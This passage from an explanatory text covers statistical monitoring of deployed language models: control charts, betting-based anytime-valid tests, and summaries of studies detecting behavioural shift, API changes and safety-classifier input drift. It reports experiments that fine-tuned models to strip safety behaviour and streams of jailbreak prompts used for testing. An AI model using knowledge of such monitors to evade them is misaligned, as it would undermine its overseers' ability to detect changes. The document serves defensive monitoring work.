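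1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

The company could instead add each day's responses to the earlier ones and test the growing total. Successive results then resemble each other, so false alarms build up more slowly, but they still build up. For a t-test at the 5% level after each of several equal, large batches, the chance of at least one false alarm so far is:

| Tests so far | Chance of at least one false alarm |
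|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

The chance of at least one false positive approaches 100% as the number of tests grows, so an analyst who keeps collecting data until a result is significant will eventually get one.

### Ten charts or one

Factories have dealt with this problem for a century. Walter Shewhart turned a series of hypothesis tests into a graph for an AT&T factory in 1924 (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025, *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*). His *control chart* plots one number from each check and signals an alarm when a point falls outside fixed limits. The usual limits lie three standard errors from the expected value, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27% per check. That is one false alarm every 370 checks on average, or about one a year with daily checks.

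A company with ten metrics could keep ten such charts. If the metrics are independent, the chance that at least one chart gives a false alarm on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.0027)¹⁰ = 0.027

This means a false alarm about every 37 checks, compared with every 370 for one joint chart with a false-alarm rate of 0.27%. The company can restore the average of 370 for the separate charts by applying a Bonferroni correction, which widens their limits from 3 to 3.64 standard errors. The choice between joint and separate charts then depends on how many metrics shift and how the metrics are correlated, as it does in a single comparison.

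### Hotelling's control chart

Hotelling published a joint chart in 1947, using tests of bombsights as his example. A company could apply it to its assistant as follows:

1. *Reference period.* While the assistant is working normally, calculate the average of every metric for each day. From these daily averages, estimate the usual mean vector μ₀ and the covariance matrix V.
2. *Control limit.* Choose a false-alarm rate per check and find the value that T² exceeds that often when nothing has shifted.
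3. *Monitoring period.* For each new day t, calculate the averages x̄ₜ and

T²ₜ = (x̄ₜ − μ₀)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x̄ₜ − μ₀)

If T²ₜ is above the limit, the company investigates. Otherwise it waits for the next day, leaving μ₀ and V as they were.

If μ₀ and V are known exactly and the averages are normally distributed, T²ₜ follows a chi-squared distribution. For a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart* (Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner, 2025) gives limits of 11.83 for two metrics and 14.15 for three. The limit for ten metrics is 26.9.

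The company has to estimate μ₀ and V, which makes the chi-squared limit too low. Chang and Ghafariasl cite a guideline of 100 to 125 observations for setting up a chart. With ten metrics and 100 reference days, T² would exceed 26.9 on about 1.3% of later days, five times the intended rate. The correct limit comes from the F distribution and is about 33. A hundred days is a long time for a model that may be replaced within months, so the company might have to estimate V from earlier releases.

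Because V comes from daily averages, it also includes the ordinary drift that occurred within a deployment during the reference period.

The company can apply the chart to live traffic or to a fixed set of prompts that it sends every day. Only the fixed set rules out a change in what users ask as the cause of an alarm.

### A weighted average of past checks

Each point on Hotelling's chart uses only one day's data, so a small shift can last for weeks without triggering an alarm. The *multivariate exponentially weighted moving average* chart, which Lowry and colleagues described in 1992, carries evidence over from day to day:

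zₜ = r (x̄ₜ − μ₀) + (1 − r) zₜ₋₁, with z₀ = 0

The constant r lies between 0 and 1. With r = 0.1, today's deviation gets a weight of 0.1, yesterday's 0.09, the day before's 0.081, and so on. With r = 1, zₜ is just today's deviation and the result is Hotelling's chart.

If the days are independent, the covariance matrix of zₜ soon settles at V multiplied by r/(2 − r). The chart therefore plots

T²ₜ = ((2 − r) / r) · zₜᵀ V⁻¹ zₜ

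Averaging reduces the noise but leaves a lasting shift in place. Let λ be the noncentrality of one day's T². After t days of a lasting shift, the noncentrality of the weighted chart is

λₜ = λ · (1 − (1 − r)ᵗ)² · (2 − r) / r

With r = 0.1, this is 0.19λ on the first day and 8λ after ten days, and it approaches 19λ. The next table gives the average number of checks until an alarm for two metrics, with limits that allow one false alarm every 200 checks. The limits are 10.6 for Hotelling's chart and 8.64 for the weighted chart. The figures for the weighted chart come from simulation. The size of the shift is √λ.

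| Size of the shift | Hotelling's chart | Weighted average, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 116 | 28 |
| 1 | 42 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The weighted chart detects a shift of size 1 about four times as fast as Hotelling's chart, but Hotelling's is slightly faster for very large shifts. A company worried about both sizes of shift can run the two charts side by side, with a stricter limit for each.

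### When neighbouring observations resemble each other

These limits assume that observations are independent over time. Language-model data can easily violate this assumption, for example when one news story prompts many similar requests within an hour. Statisticians call the correlation between observations at different times *autocorrelation*.

Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues simulated a T² chart designed for independent observations. With independent data, it gave a false alarm every 370 checks on average, as intended. With autocorrelated data, false alarms became much more frequent as the autocorrelation rose. We can calculate the effect for a chart that tracks two metrics over seven responses per check and uses the right variance for single responses but treats them as independent. If each response has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous one, a false alarm occurs about every 34 checks.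 If the correlation is 0.7, one occurs about every five checks.

The remedy that Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues develop is to include the autocorrelation in V:

V = (1/n²) Σ (n − |k|) Γ(k)

The sum runs over all k from −(n − 1) to n − 1, and Γ(k) is the covariance matrix between responses that are k steps apart. This restores the interval of 370, but responses that resemble each other still provide less information than independent ones. With three otherwise unrelated metrics and seven responses per check, a shift of half an error standard deviation in every metric takes 7.7 checks to detect when the responses are independent and 115 when their autocorrelation is 0.7.

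A popular alternative is to predict each response from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, called *residuals*. In one simulated setting with two metrics, an autocorrelation of 0.7 and three responses per check, a chart of the original data took 95 checks on average to detect a shift, while the residual chart took 228. The chart of the original data gave the first alarm in 68% of the simulations and the residual chart in 27%. The residual chart is slower here because a lasting shift has also moved the previous response, so the prediction includes 70% of the shift and only 30% remains in the residual.

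These simulations assume that responses within a check are autocorrelated but that separate checks are independent. If results are positively correlated from day to day, Hotelling's chart with a well-estimated V keeps its false-alarm rate per day, but the false alarms come in clusters. The weighted-average chart raises more false alarms than intended, because it adds up deviations that tend to have the same sign. With r = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.3 between successive days, the true variance of zₜ is 1.7 times the value given by the formula.

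### Testing by betting

A control chart gives false alarms at a known average interval for as long as monitoring continues. An *anytime-valid* test offers a stronger guarantee, because the probability that it ever gives a false alarm is at most α, however often the analyst looks at the data.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each observation, the bettor chooses a bet that would be fair, or unfavourable, if the hypothesis were true. The observation then multiplies the wealth by a factor Sₜ:

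Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × Sₜ, with W₀ = 1

The test rejects the hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. The guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*. If wealth in a fair game reached 20 with a probability above 5%, a bettor who stopped at that moment would have, on average, more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, the starting wealth, so the game would not be fair.

Take the prompts on which wrongful refusals started or stopped after the company added its new system prompt. If the refusal rate has not shifted, each such change is equally likely to be a start or a stop. The company could bet half its wealth on a start every time, so that its wealth is multiplied by 1.5 after a start and by 0.5 after a stop. There were two stops and nine starts. If the stops came first, the final wealth is

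0.5² × 1.5⁹ = 9.6

This is not enough to reject, but the company may keep sending prompts without the correction that an ordinary t-test would need. If the next two changes are also starts, the wealth rises to 21.6 and the test rejects.

### Toxicity and translation, followed prompt by prompt

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied this method to a behaviour score between 0 and 1. Their test sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one. If b is the original model's score and b′ the current model's, the wealth changes by the factor

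Sₜ = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. Its output stays between −½ and ½, which keeps the factor positive. If the scores of both models follow the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the expected factor is at most 1. Because the network can learn any pattern in the scores, the test can detect changes in spread or shape as well as in the average.

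The constant ε is a tolerance. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The test therefore ignores changes up to ε. With ε = 0, it tests for any change.

The first experiment used no tolerance. The researchers trained three open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove their safety behaviour, and saved ten versions of each model during training. The models continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings, and an automated service scored the toxicity of each continuation. With up to 2,000 prompts per test and 48 repetitions, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Detecting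 more distant versions took fewer prompts, often only hundreds.

To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In 24 repetitions with up to 4,000 prompts each, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. They also compared each of the ten altered Llama versions with itself. Nine gave no false alarms, and the other gave two in 24 (8%).

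They ran an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same data for comparison, repeating it after every 25 prompts.

| Model compared with itself | Betting test | Repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0% | 8.3% |

Repeated testing does raise the false-alarm rate, as Richter and colleagues conclude from this result, but their data are only weak evidence for it. A rate of 8.3% is two false alarms in 24 runs, and a test with a true rate of 5% would give at least two about a third of the time. With up to 160 looks at the data, we would expect far more than two. The ordinary test probably gave so few because it doesn't account for both samples coming from the same prompts, which makes it too cautious.

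The second experiment added a tolerance. The researchers trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics or translation, and all five versions became more toxic on average. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than one trained to refuse less. The lowest tolerance was 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with a higher temperature and other changed sampling settings. At this tolerance, the test detected all five versions in all 24 runs of 4,000 prompts. It detected each version less often as the tolerance approached that version's distance from the original.

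In the translation experiment, the tolerance was about 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and Llama 3 with worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised Llama 3's average score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.297, and the test distinguished it from Llama 3 in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. Aya translates better, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that performance has got worse.

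With larger models, the test found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Worked examples raised the score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, and Aya-23-35B scored 0.123. The tolerance therefore allowed a change about as large as the one being tested, so the result was predictable.

The tolerance is hard to choose because its scale has no direct meaning. The estimated distance between two models also kept rising as the network was given more data, up to the full set of prompts. A tolerance estimated from a small sample may therefore be too low, and a long enough test would then reject a difference that the company meant to allow.

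A tolerance also makes it harder to detect a change that comes late. If nothing changes and the network stops betting, the wealth still shrinks by the factor e^ε at every prompt. With a tolerance of 0.0038, 4,000 such prompts would reduce it to about 0.00000025, and the test would have to make up that loss before it could detect a real change. The company should probably start a new test after every known update, though each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

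### A betting test for several metrics

Richter and colleagues tested only one behaviour score at a time. To track several together, they propose giving the network all the scores for each response, using prompts that can bring out every behaviour being tested. This joint test could use correlations between the scores, but it allows only one overall tolerance. A company that accepts a larger change in flattery than in harmful compliance would need a separate test for each score, with a Bonferroni correction.

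With ten metrics, the correction raises the wealth needed in each test from 20 to 200. If the company only wants to know whether anything has changed, it can instead average the ten wealths and reject when the average reaches 20. This is valid however the metrics are correlated, because an average of fair games is also fair. It also never needs more data than the correction, since a wealth of 200 in one test brings the average to at least 20.

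A closer relative of Hotelling's test would bet on a weighted sum of the metrics. If dₜ is the list of differences on prompt t, the factor would be

Sₜ = 1 + aᵀdₜ

The weights a would be proportional to S⁻¹d̄, calculated from earlier prompts only and scaled so that the factor is never negative. If no average has shifted, the expected factor is 1 for any such weights, so the guarantee holds without normally distributed data or a large sample, provided the prompts are drawn independently from the same population. There seem to be no published results from such a test on language models' safety metrics.

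### Hourly checks on 189 commercial services

The largest monitoring study here tracked *log-probabilities* instead of behaviour. Some services report the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each of the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and asked for one token in return. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different log-probabilities each time, partly because it processes other users' requests in the same batch.

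Their statistic compares the average log-probability of each token in two sets of responses, and then averages the absolute differences over all K tokens:

(1/K) Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

This combines the signals from all tokens into one number without using a covariance matrix. That is reasonable, since T² would lose much of its power with about 20 tokens and only 24 responses on each side.

Chauvin and colleagues tried a permutation test in the laboratory on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. A changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the MMD test from Gao and colleagues. Their test could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

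They used a different rule for the live services. For each hour, they compared two neighbouring windows of 24 responses, and they reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. Such a high threshold makes sense because the endpoints add up to 42.8 years of monitoring, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons, and a false-alarm rate of 0.27% would have produced about 1,000 false alarms. But the rule has no known false-alarm rate, and each endpoint is tested separately.

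It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of the 37. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Some of the changes may not affect users. On one endpoint the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

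### A fixed or a moving reference period

Some systems are supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents based on GPT-4o mini that asked each other questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning.

The researchers turned each agent's responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measured the distances between agents and between times, and reduced the whole system to a single number per time step. They then tracked that number on an ordinary control chart. The method is joint because every agent and every question contributes to the number, but the number doesn't show which agent changed. The researchers also calculated each time step's number from the complete record, including later time steps, so live monitoring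 would need an adapted version.

The chart gave repeated alarms with a fixed reference period, because the agents had learned new answers, but few with a moving reference period of the latest 200 steps. Helm and colleagues point out that with a moving reference, the chart also misses harmful changes if they come slowly enough. Even a sudden, lasting shift stops causing alarms once the reference period contains only steps from after the shift.

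Hotelling's chart can also use either a moving reference or the original release, and a company can use both. It can base daily alarms on the moving reference and compare the assistant with the original release every few months, using tolerance margins it set in advance. The second comparison measures the combined effect of changes that were each too small to trigger a daily alarm.

### Monitoring the scores of safety classifiers

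Many assistants rely on a *safety classifier*, a separate model that rates how harmful a request or reply is. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether a monitor can detect a change in such a classifier's inputs. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set.

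Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from another collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 combinations of classifier, type of change, window length and random seed, the monitor detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100, the average detection delay was 39.7 prompts.

The prompts switched from harmless to mostly harmful, which is a very large change, so the monitor would probably need longer to detect a subtler one. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, and the classifier may still be rating every prompt correctly.

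Leong set the alarm limit by running the monitor on 50 streams that contained no change, recording the highest value in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values. This method accounts for repeated checks within a stream, and a company could set the limit for a T² chart in the same way. The limit holds only for streams of similar length and content. When the traffic was more varied than the calibration data, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent.

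Leong also tried a betting test with the same settings for all four classifiers. It gave false alarms on at most 1% of the unchanged streams, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the first monitor. But it detected only 57% to 77% of the changes for the two classifiers based on large language models.

All of these tests track one score from one classifier, so they are separate tests. The software can also run a second detector on the classifier's internal representations, with a correction for using two detectors, but it does not combine the two signals into one statistic.

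### Many configurations under one model name

A control chart relies on the assumption that the reference period describes one stable system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, found that this can be false even when the model's name stays the same. With each response, OpenAI's older interface returns a *system fingerprint*, a code identifying the configuration that served the request. Between March and May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, always using the same prompt, settings and account.

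Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name. Names that include a date, which users generally take to mean a fixed version, also returned dozens of fingerprints.

The study counted fingerprints for each name separately and ran no statistical test, joint or otherwise. It also did not measure behaviour, and a new fingerprint could reflect different hardware with no noticeable effect on the answers. Chauvin and colleagues had monitored the log-probabilities of one of the same dated models, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025 without detecting a change. In the later study, that name returned 129 fingerprints. The two periods do not overlap, and a rule based on recent variation would treat constant switching between configurations as normal.

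If a service provides such a code, the company should store it with every response. Then, if T² rises above the limit, the company can check whether new codes appeared at the same time and whether the shift is limited to the responses with those codes.
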